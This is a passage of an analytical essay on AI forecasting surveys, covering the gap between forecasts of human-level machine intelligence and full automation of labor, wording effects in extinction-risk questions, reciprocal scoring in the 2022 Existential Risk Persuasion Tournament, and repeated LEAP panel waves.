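Jobs consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should give FAOL at least a 50% chance by the same year. Yet in every wave of the survey, the researchers' combined forecast put FAOL more than half a century after HLMI.

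Carelessness is a poor explanation for why respondents forecast FAOL so much later than HLMI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the combination so strange that he wondered whether respondents were choosing not to think about it too hard. He asked whether they really expect AI to be capable of doing everything better than humans and the world then to leave it unused for generations. That is a fair question for anyone who holds both views, but the survey doesn't show that anyone does. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants got the HLMI question and others got the FAOL question, so no one had the chance to notice a conflict. Carelessness would also make answers to both questions noisier, but it would not push the FAOL date later four times in a row. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that few people dropped out of the survey partway, whereas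 bored respondents usually do.

A more charitable explanation is that jobs really are harder to automate than tasks. A surgeon performs procedures, but she also decides which one comes next, notices when something is wrong, and is responsible for the result. Noticing and deciding could count as tasks too, and the definition of HLMI does include "every" task. Still, a researcher who takes "task" to mean something that could be put in a benchmark will give an earlier date for HLMI than for the automation of any whole profession, without contradicting herself.

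The survey team suggests a narrower version of this, that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The team's data count against it. When respondents named the jobs they expected to be among the last to go, the most answers fell under computer and mathematical occupations (91), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts, media and sports (39). The building trades were not in the top five. In a separate question, researchers gave a 50% chance that a machine could install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, which is earlier than their date for HLMI even though wiring is fiddly physical work. Slow progress in robotics therefore can't explain why FAOL is forecast for the next century, at least for most respondents.

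Some respondents may also have read the FAOL question as being about adoption, despite the instruction not to. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of a society in which nobody works, which could easily be a century away even if the machines were ready much sooner. Some commentary on the survey suggests that laws or customs might keep AI out of at least one profession indefinitely. A respondent who has this in mind and forgets the instruction will give a very late date, because a single protected profession is enough to delay the whole event. The published answers don't rule out this explanation, and it fits the size of the gap better than most of the alternatives do.

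Question order may also contribute to the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Just before respondents reach the FAOL question, they name the occupation they think will be hardest to automate and estimate when that will happen. FAOL can't come before that date. People who answer the HLMI question get no such prompt and may picture a typical task instead of the hardest one. The 2023 forecasts for a specific hard task give this some independent support. Researchers put the 50% date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, while other researchers put HLMI 24 years away, even though HLMI is meant to cover "every task". (HLMI might not require solving such problems, since most human workers can't solve them either.) But that difference is only three years, compared with 69 between HLMI and FAOL. If a concrete hard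 case has an effect of only that size, question order explains little of the gap, unless naming one's own hardest case has a much stronger effect than reading someone else's.

The missing instruction about disruption to science could also matter, since respondents who answer about FAOL can take wars and collapses into account. A researcher who thinks FAOL is 80% likely by 2116 if science continues undisturbed would have to see a 37.5% chance that some disaster prevents it for the whole period to lower her overall forecast to 50% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). A few researchers may think that, but it would be a surprising view for the typical one.

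The team says it does not know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that this was still true after the fourth wave. The best guess seems to be that respondents read feasibility as adoption, and that question order also contributes somewhat. The surveys can't show whether this is right, because everyone who answered about FAOL went through the same sequence of occupations and none of them got the instruction about disruption. An organiser could test it fairly cheaply by asking a random half of respondents about FAOL without asking about occupations first, and by giving both questions the same instructions.

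For now, it is hard to justify quoting either the HLMI date or the FAOL date without the other, yet news stories nearly always give the HLMI date. In 2022 Grace acknowledged that her own headline figure "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers. In 2023 the team also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress forward gave a median of 19 years to go, much nearer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is only weak support for the earlier date, because each researcher judged one area, and AI can't do "every task" until the slowest area reaches human level.

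### Versions of the extinction question

Wording also matters for the best-known number from these surveys, which is about extinction. Respondents to the general version of the question estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It is a mistake to report their answer as the chance that everyone dies, because they should also count outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

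In 2023 AI Impacts used four versions of a question about extinction risk from AI. Besides the basic version, one added a time limit of 100 years, and another specified the cause as human inability to control advanced AI systems. The last asked people to divide their probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as an example of the worst. The median answer was 10% for the version about losing control and 5% for the other three.

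That last result is inconsistent in the same way as the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Losing control is one of several ways AI could lead to extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Again, different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause probably raised the estimate because it gave respondents a specific scenario to picture, while the general question left them to think of scenarios themselves. The time limit did not change the median. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* thought the limit explained some of the difference between versions, but also found it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away. If most researchers agree that it doesn't, the limit should have little effect.

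Differences among researchers who answered the same version of the question are far larger than any of these wording effects. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares language models' answers to the general question with those of 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority with very high answers pulls the mean up. A report could therefore accurately give the researchers' estimate as 5% or 16%, depending on whether it used the median or the mean.

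In the December 2024 wave, according to Portfolio, the median answer to the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report, gives the same median and a rounded mean of 18%. The median doubled, but the mean rose by only two points. People like round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few more respondents choose the higher figure. Portfolio also reports that, with three versions of the question pooled, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If two or three in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the pooled median would have been below 10%. Worry probably increased between the waves, but by an amount closer to the rise in the mean.

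Some critics object to asking about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that framing the question this way promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. The complaint has some merit, since respondents have to give a number for an event that many of them may never have thought about. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write anything they liked. This shows that extinction isn't what most AI researchers spend their time worrying about, but not how likely they think it is. A homeowner can sincerely give a fire a 1% chance and still not list it among her worries.

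### Very small probabilities

The range Kauk reports starts at 0%, so at least about one researcher in twenty answered zero. Some of them may think extinction from AI is impossible, while others may think it is very unlikely but not be used to writing 0.01% in a box that asks for a percentage. Both groups' answers are recorded as zero, though someone who believes in a 1-in-10,000 risk and someone who believes in none could reasonably disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

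Rounding can also raise a forecast. If the researcher who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 feels that "0" is too strong and writes "1", she overstates her belief a hundredfold. Percentages encourage this because 1% looks like the smallest proper answer. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave much lower answers about extinction risks when the scale offered odds of the form "1 in X". Those lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate, because a scale that runs down to one in a billion suggests to respondents that tiny numbers are normal. Both scales influence the answer, as the fixed years do, and for an event that has never happened there is no record of frequencies to show which scale gets closer.

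Careless answers also distort the mean more when most people's true answers are near zero, because nobody can answer below zero to offset the answers that are too high. If 96% of people in a survey believe a risk is practically nil and answer 0%, and the other 4% pick a number at random between 0 and 100%, the random answers average 50% and raise the overall mean to 2%. A real risk of 2% would be alarming, but this figure comes entirely from random answers. The median stays at zero, which is a good reason to prefer medians for rare events, although they ignore a minority that may have good grounds for concern. Correcting for careless answers would not reduce a median of 5% or 10% among AI researchers to a tiny number, but a mean of 1% or 2% from a survey of the public is weak evidence that people believe the risk is that large.

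### What a survey date can support

Surveys produce only approximate dates. In 2023, the same population gave 2040, 2057 or 2116 for roughly the same event, depending on which form they filled in. A survey is therefore not precise enough to support plans that would be right for 2047 but badly wrong for 2060. That would be true even if AI researchers were excellent forecasters, and Sarma and colleagues note that these researchers have had no chance to show this for general AI.

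Changes between survey waves are more reliable, because the wording stays the same and its effects should largely cancel out. The surveys are good evidence that, between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner. They are weaker evidence that the forecast moved a further five years earlier by the end of 2024, because that change is smaller and the press reports give it without a margin of error.

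The wording also affects the early part of the curves less than the middle. In the 2023 combined forecast, the probability reaches 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL. Those dates are ten years apart, while the 50% dates are 69 years apart. On either question, then, AI researchers as a group saw at least a 10% chance of machines matching people at everything by the late 2030s. That may be more useful to know than the 50% date, since people usually prepare for serious events while the probability is still well below 50%.

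A forecast can't safely be quoted without the question it answers. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct this mistake in its own report on LEAP, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The report had presented a figure as the probability of rapid AI progress, but the figure was a forecast of how many panelists would later say that such progress had happened.

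## Rewarding accuracy and persuasion: the 2022 tournament

People may answer even a well-worded question carelessly if they have no reason to think hard. A flat survey fee, such as the $50 that AI Impacts usually offers, doesn't reward careful thought, though many respondents work hard anyway because they care about the subject. A bonus based on a proper scoring rule gives the others a reason to work hard too.

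A bonus for accuracy is hard to offer for a forecast about 2100. At an interest rate of 3% after inflation, a promise made in 2022 to pay $1,000 in 2100 is worth about $100, and most adult forecasters will not live to collect it. For forecasts of human extinction, the bonus would also reward understating the risk, because the organisers can pay only if people are still alive, and in that case a forecast of 0% scores best. A forecaster who thinks extinction has a 20% chance would therefore win the most by answering 0%.

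Organisers can instead pay for forecasts of nearer events that might lead to the distant one. They can also pay people to predict one another's forecasts, and anyone can check those predictions as soon as the forecasts are submitted.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, worked out a scheme for paying people to predict each other. It has four steps:

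1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that have no contact with each other.
2. Everyone answers the same question, such as "How likely is it that a pandemic will kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100?"
3. The organisers find each team's median answer.
4. They pay each forecaster according to how close her answer is to the other team's median, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance.

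Suppose team A's answers are 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 20%, and team B's are 2%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 10%. Team A's members can be scored without waiting until 2100, by squaring the difference in percentage points between each answer and team B's median of 5%. The member who said 4% gets a penalty of 1, and the one who said 20% gets a penalty of 225.

A forecaster can't see the other team's answers. If she expects its members to research the question and report what they find, her best guess at their median is the answer she would reach through careful research, so she has to do the research too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

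An answer that takes no effort can also be a Schelling point. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If Anna and Bob write 0, Charlie can win only by writing 0 too, however good his model is. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, only 500 million can win, provided that everyone who does the modelling reaches the same answer. That strong assumption looks doubtful for a question like extinction from AI, on which people who have thought about it for years still disagree.

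The paper also has a mathematical model of the incentive. In simplified form, suppose a forecaster gives weight a to being right and weight b to matching the others, and that both penalties are squared distances. Her best report is

(a × her estimate of the truth + b × her estimate of the others' answer) / (a + b)

If a forecaster has no reason to think that the others are wrong in a particular direction, her own estimate matches the one she expects from them, and she reports it honestly. But if she believes a risk is 10%, expects the other team to say 2%, and gives three times as much weight to matching them as to being right, she reports (10 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 4%. A larger prize encourages more research, but it also leads a dissenter to report a number further from her own view.

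Karger and colleagues propose recruiting only people with strong forecasting records, so that nobody expects the other team to be biased. This should work well for questions similar to those the forecasters earned their records on. It is less convincing for AI, because a person can trust other forecasters on elections and still think they are badly wrong about AI.

A forecaster who knows something that the other team doesn't can also score better by ignoring it, since using the information would move her forecast away from their median. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers, so the organisers need to keep the teams anonymous or use more than two teams.

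### Two experiments, and the problem of shared mistakes

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether paying people to match others makes them less accurate than paying them to be right. They analysed 1,284 online participants' forecasts of ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Central Park and new COVID-19 cases in India. Everyone got about $5, and each group had five $100 prizes. In one group the prizes went to the most accurate forecasters. In another they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and in a third the team drew the winners at random.

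In the table, 0 is the average error of the group with random prizes, and lower scores are better.

| Group | People | Median error score | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
| Superforecasters, prizes for accuracy | 17 | −0.87 | 135 |

The two groups with meaningful prizes were about equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both were more accurate than the group with random prizes. The superforecasters were more accurate still, and their lead over the first two groups was larger than the improvement from either kind of prize. Some of that lead probably came from the extra time they spent.

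The matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03) on a second measure, which added up the squared distance between the outcome and each of the five percentiles that people gave. This is weak evidence against the method, because a forecaster gets the best expected score on this measure by putting all five percentiles at her best guess. The measure therefore penalises people who honestly report a wide range, and the matching group's typical range was wider on eight of the ten questions.

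A more important limitation is that the participants were trying to match superforecasters who were competing for a prize for accuracy. Those superforecasters had good reason to track reality, so predicting their answers was a sensible way to get close to the truth. The experiment did not test what happens when two groups each try to match the other, as they must when the method is used for forecasts about 2100.

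The second experiment did use two teams in this way. In the summer of 2020, about two dozen forecasters with strong records spent two weeks predicting US deaths from COVID-19, and how much each of 13 policies or policy bundles would change the total if the government introduced it immediately. Most of these questions can't be resolved, because nobody can observe the same year both with and without a federal mask mandate. The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated the difference at 15% on average.

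The method rewards agreement, so a correlation of 0.83 does not show that the forecasts were accurate. The forecasts of total deaths, which can be checked, were much too low. The pooled median was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, while the United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Karger and colleagues describe the 2020 result as close to the panel's 75th percentile, but their table lists that percentile as 333,000.

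Other projections at the time were similar, so there is no reason to think that a different incentive would have produced a better forecast. But the forecasters could share an error of this size and still collect their bonuses. If both teams read the same news and trust the same models, their medians will be close together however wrong they are. The mathematical model avoids this problem only by assuming that each forecaster's information is unbiased. Adding more forecasters doesn't help either, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between them.

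Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that predicting opinions is only a "silver standard" and that predicting outcomes is the gold standard. They would trust a silver measure only if it proves useful, for example if people who score well on it also accurately predict events that can be checked. They therefore recommend "shadowing", in which forecasters give their own view on a distant question and separately predict the views of others.

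### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) applied these ideas from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, many of which were about the same event by different dates (2030, 2050 and 2100). Participants who mention 59 questions probably count each event once. The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast privately, then discussed their forecasts in teams, and later exchanged arguments with other teams. Superforecasters and experts worked together so that each group could hear the other's arguments. Each team also wrote a summary of its main arguments.

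According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the prize money was for things other than predicting extinction, which avoids rewarding people for putting its probability at 0%. Participants could earn money by forecasting nearer events, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, by persuading others, and by predicting what others would say.

For dates after 2030, the organisers used a version of shadowing. Participants gave their own forecasts, then predicted the forecasts of the experts and the superforecasters. Only the predictions about other people counted towards the reciprocal score, so participants who disagreed with the others could state their real views without losing money. But no payment depended directly on how carefully they had thought about those views.

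Paying for persuasion risks rewarding clever arguments for false conclusions. The organisers planned bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other participants' views accurately. This is better than rewarding persuasion alone, but for questions about 2100 it still relies on the silver standard.

### The forecasts for 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for all causes combined. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts in the last two rows are specialists in the risk in question.

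| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The institute says the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. However, the experts' probability of extinction is between seven and eight times the superforecasters' for either cause. The gap on AI is larger in percentage points mainly because both groups think AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. For catastrophe, the superforecasters considered nuclear war the more likely cause, giving it 4% and AI about 2%.

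The question on AI extinction risk counted any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The 2023 AI Impacts survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, so its 5% is not comparable with the tournament experts' 3%. Many participants with low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone, and one team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara. Participants with higher estimates cited the speed of recent progress and the possibility that an AI system could design or release a pathogen.

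In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the tournament, recalled 6% and 1% as the forecasts for AI, but those are the median forecasts for all causes combined. He also warned that nobody yet knows how to elicit very small probabilities well, so both groups' numbers could be too high or too low.

The institute also found that participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of every risk. If people who predict others' views well also predict events well, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. However, a simpler explanation is that most people assume others think roughly as they do. If the median forecast of a risk is 3%, someone who estimates 1% and expects others to agree will be off by two points, while someone who estimates 20% and expects others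 to agree will be off by 17, whichever of them is right about the risk. The superforecasters' advantage at reciprocal scoring also came from predicting the views of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years. They predicted the experts' views no better than the experts did.

The background material on AI risk was also an obvious source of shared error, because four of the seven earlier estimates it listed were 5%. A participant who wanted to guess what others would say had good reason to start from 5%, even if she thought that estimate was wrong.

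### The dates for AGI

The tournament asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in several ways. One question used four tests for "advanced AI". A single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports these results:

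| Question | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| AGI by 2070 (survey after the tournament) | 13% | 25% |

The superforecasters expected advanced AI by 2060, but in a later survey they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. These forecasts may be consistent, because advanced AI only had to pass four tests. That is a lower bar than the later survey's definition of AGI, which was cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or a comparably profound transformation. The AI Impacts surveys found a similar gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for jobs.

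Another pair of answers is harder to defend. Participants estimated the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as world economic output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year. They also estimated the chance of growth that fast by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability can't be lower. But the superforecasters' median was 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100, and the AI specialists' was 15% and 5%. If the same people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves, because a median can't fall unless at least one person's answer does. Participants received no reward for accuracy in this survey, and they probably pictured a more dramatic scenario when asked about "transformative AI" than when asked about growth.

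Participants stopped updating their tournament forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The later survey ran until February 2023, so some respondents had already seen ChatGPT.

### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months, the superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that neither group materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

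The superforecasters did move closer to one another. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of their median dates for advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament, while the AI specialists' rose by 35%. On the question about Bostrom, the standard deviation fell by 42% among the superforecasters and roughly tripled among the specialists. But only nine specialists gave a date for advanced AI and five answered the question about Bostrom, so a large change in one person's forecast could have produced either increase.

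More statistical testing would help readers tell which differences are larger than chance. The Unjournal, an independent evaluator of research, published two evaluations of the tournament paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). In a later comment under the institute's announcement, The Unjournal used a comparison by the language model Claude to report that some changes in the journal version might reflect the evaluators' advice, but that the authors had not followed several major suggestions, including one for further statistical metrics and inference. It acknowledged that Claude or the evaluators might be wrong, or that the changes might not have been warranted, and invited the authors to respond.

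The gap in the extinction forecasts is probably too large to be explained by who happened to take part. A commenter under the same announcement noted that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the median was about twice the lower end for superforecasters, and about three times the lower end for specialists in particular risks.

Two people who share all their evidence and reason consistently should reach the same forecast if they start from the same assumptions, but they can still disagree if they don't. Suppose Maya gives a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction and Tom gives 0.1%, and both then learn something they agree is three times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. Both should triple their odds. Maya's go from 1:9 to 1:3, which is 25%, and Tom's go from 1:999 to 1:333, or about 0.3%. Both have updated correctly, and the gap between them in percentage points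 has more than doubled.

There is good evidence that the participants started from different assumptions. The institute found that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests a general view about how fragile the world is. Some of this correlation could reflect how people use numbers, since someone who never gives a probability below 1% will seem worried about every risk. But the most and least concerned participants also agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about what would follow from events that both expected.

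Different AGI dates explain only a small part of the gap, and most of the disagreement was about what happens once AGI exists. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, and AI specialists put it at 6%. Without that condition, the same people had forecast a 0.225% and 2% chance of extinction from AI. Assuming that AGI arrives reduced the ratio between the groups from about nine to six.

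Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when no result would soon prove them wrong. The researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern fits the explanation, but it would also appear if these people sincerely expected the danger to arrive late. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk, which is stronger evidence for the explanation. They had months of discussion in which to learn what the others thought, so some of them may not have been listening closely.

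The incentives gave participants little reason to move toward the other side's view. For questions about 2100, a participant could earn money by predicting that view accurately without giving it any weight in her own forecast. She could also earn money by persuading others, which rewarded arguing for her own view more than considering theirs. Larger prizes of the same kind might therefore have helped participants predict their opponents' views without bringing the two sides closer to agreement.

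Participants had many complaints about the discussions. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, often waited more than a week for feedback, and had forgotten most of the details by the time it came. His team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous, and he would have preferred three to five. Another wanted live calls because he doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects well in comment threads. Others remembered teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, thought the debates were productive for a couple of weeks and then dragged on for most of three months. He wanted to concentrate on a few central disagreements, but the organisers asked each person to cover at least 15 questions.

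The effort also led people to drop out. A commenter put the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. When an expert left, the team lost someone who might have changed a superforecaster's mind. One participant thought the dropouts contributed to the lack of convergence, but that other causes mattered more, including both groups' biases and loyalty to one's own team.

Karger rejects limited engagement as the main explanation for the disagreement, because a later project in which concerned and sceptical forecasters spent 50 to 100 hours on AI risk also produced little agreement. That is strong evidence that more discussion wouldn't have led the most committed people to agree. It is weaker evidence about the typical participant in 2022, since the later project deliberately chose people with sharply opposed views.

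Each group's distrust of the other's expertise probably did as much damage as poor discussion. McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Some teams wrote in their summaries that AI experts had a record of excessive optimism about their field. The experts could reply that superforecasters had earned their reputation on short-range questions, mostly about politics, and knew much less about the technology. Both arguments are reasonable, but either one lets a person dismiss the other side's disagreement as bias instead of treating it as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute found no overall winner on the tournament's near-term questions, so those results have not settled the matter.

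## Asking the same panel again and again

The 2022 tournament closed just before ChatGPT came out, and each AI Impacts wave surveys a new list of researchers, so neither shows how the same people reacted to later developments. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can separate changes of mind from changes in who answered.

Suppose five panelists forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030, and two of them drop out before the organisers ask again.

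| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | no answer |
| Ben | 15% | no answer |
| Cleo | 20% | 20% |
| Dev | 30% | 35% |
| Eva | 40% | 45% |
| Median of everyone who answered | 20% | 35% |
| Median of the three who answered twice | 30% | 35% |

The reported median rises by 15 points. Without Ana and Ben, the first median would have been 30%, so ten of those points come from their leaving and five from the remaining panellists raising their forecasts. Organisers who surveyed two separate groups could see the same rise, but they couldn't tell how much of it came from a change in who answered.

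Murphy and colleagues report that 23% fewer experts completed LEAP's second wave than its first, though the third wave lost only another 4%. Comparing only people who answered both times solves the problem in the table, but the result describes only those who stayed. People who keep answering long surveys about AI may follow the subject more closely than people who stop.

### What happens in a wave

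Each wave has five or six forecasting questions, which panelists see along with resolution criteria and historical data. For the question about work hours, they gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts for 2025, 2027 and 2030. The historical data helps people who don't know the subject, but it also gives everyone the same starting point. If panelists had seen the later, higher estimate of current work hours instead of 2%, they might well have given higher forecasts.

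Panelists also explain each forecast in writing. The experts' explanations average 92 words, while 23% of the superforecasters' run to more than 200.

Experts get about $167 for each survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. When a question resolves, the team uses scoring rules to award further prizes for accuracy. It also awards prizes for the best written explanations, which people and language models judge. The team keeps the judging criteria secret so that nobody can write to please the judges. The median time spent on a survey is 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for members of the public. These times are probably too low, because the clock stops whenever someone leaves the survey page, even to look something up.

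### What the panel expected in 2025

The first three waves, all in 2025, produced these forecasts from the median expert:

| Quantity | Recent level | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% in 2030 |
| US electricity used for AI | 1% | 7% in 2030, 12% in 2040 |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% in 2030, 30% in 2040 |
| Global private investment in AI | $130 billion | $260 billion in 2030 |

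These are large changes, but far smaller than the leaders of AI companies were predicting. The public expected even smaller changes, with a median of 10% for work hours.

Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected slightly less progress. The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, followed the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups also gave similar forecasts for nearer events and disagreed mainly about catastrophe, so the contrast with that tournament is smaller than it seems.

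The experts disagreed a lot with one another, which the medians don't show. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

Murphy and colleagues measure how much of the spread comes from disagreement and how much from each person's own doubt. They turn each expert's three percentiles into a full distribution, mix the distributions together, and split the variance of the mixture:

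total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose two forecasters' distributions are centred on 10% and 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average individual variance is 10² = 100. The two means each lie 10 points from their average of 20%, so their variance is also 100. The total is 200, half from each forecaster's own doubt and half from disagreement between them. Across all the LEAP questions that allowed this calculation, doubt made up 49% of the variance and disagreement 51%. For work hours, doubt made up 65% of the variance for 2025 but only 53% for 2030, so disagreement had a larger share at the later date. These shares are approximate because the shape of each person's distribution has to be estimated from three numbers.

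### A share of votes is not a probability

The institute had to correct the LEAP result that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panelists had actually forecast what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress. This method, called intersubjective resolution, settles a question using people's later opinions instead of a direct measurement.

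A panelist's answer to LEAP's question can differ from her probability of rapid progress even if she reasons perfectly. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance of happening. She expects 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 5% to choose it if it doesn't. Her correct answer to LEAP's question is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 5% = 27%, well below 40%.

The blogger titotal, who described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, also thinks respondents probably misread the long, complicated question. If so, the 23% mixes answers to two different questions. The correction can't recover the probability the institute first claimed to have measured.

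A summary caused trouble again after the fifth wave, in February 2026. Good Judgment, the company that supplies the superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post had left out important nuance from the full report. The question was when AI would beat the institute's own forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but it based its complaint on the institute's own report.

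### How the same people changed their minds

In April and May 2026, the eighth wave repeated a question from the first. Panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 by dividing 100% among levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("century"), agriculture at 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at 10 ("epoch").

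The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters. That is about two-thirds of the 399 on the original panel.

| | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
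| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' shift is noticeable but modest, since a panelist can raise her average by 0.20 by moving 20 percentage points from "century" to "millennium". About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, and most of these larger changes cancelled out in the average.

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The level that superforecasters most often considered most likely changed from "decade" in 2025 to "century" in 2026, which had already been the experts' most common choice.

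A matched sample can't show why people changed their forecasts. They had seen nine more months of AI progress, but they had also been answering a survey about AI throughout that time, which could have changed their views too. The organisers could measure the survey's effect by asking newly recruited experts the same question and comparing their answers with the panel's.

In the same wave, the superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts on some questions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task a system can complete, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The median superforecaster thought AI would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. In the earlier waves, by contrast, the experts tended to expect more progress where the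 groups differed.

### An 80% chance of a majority vote on AGI

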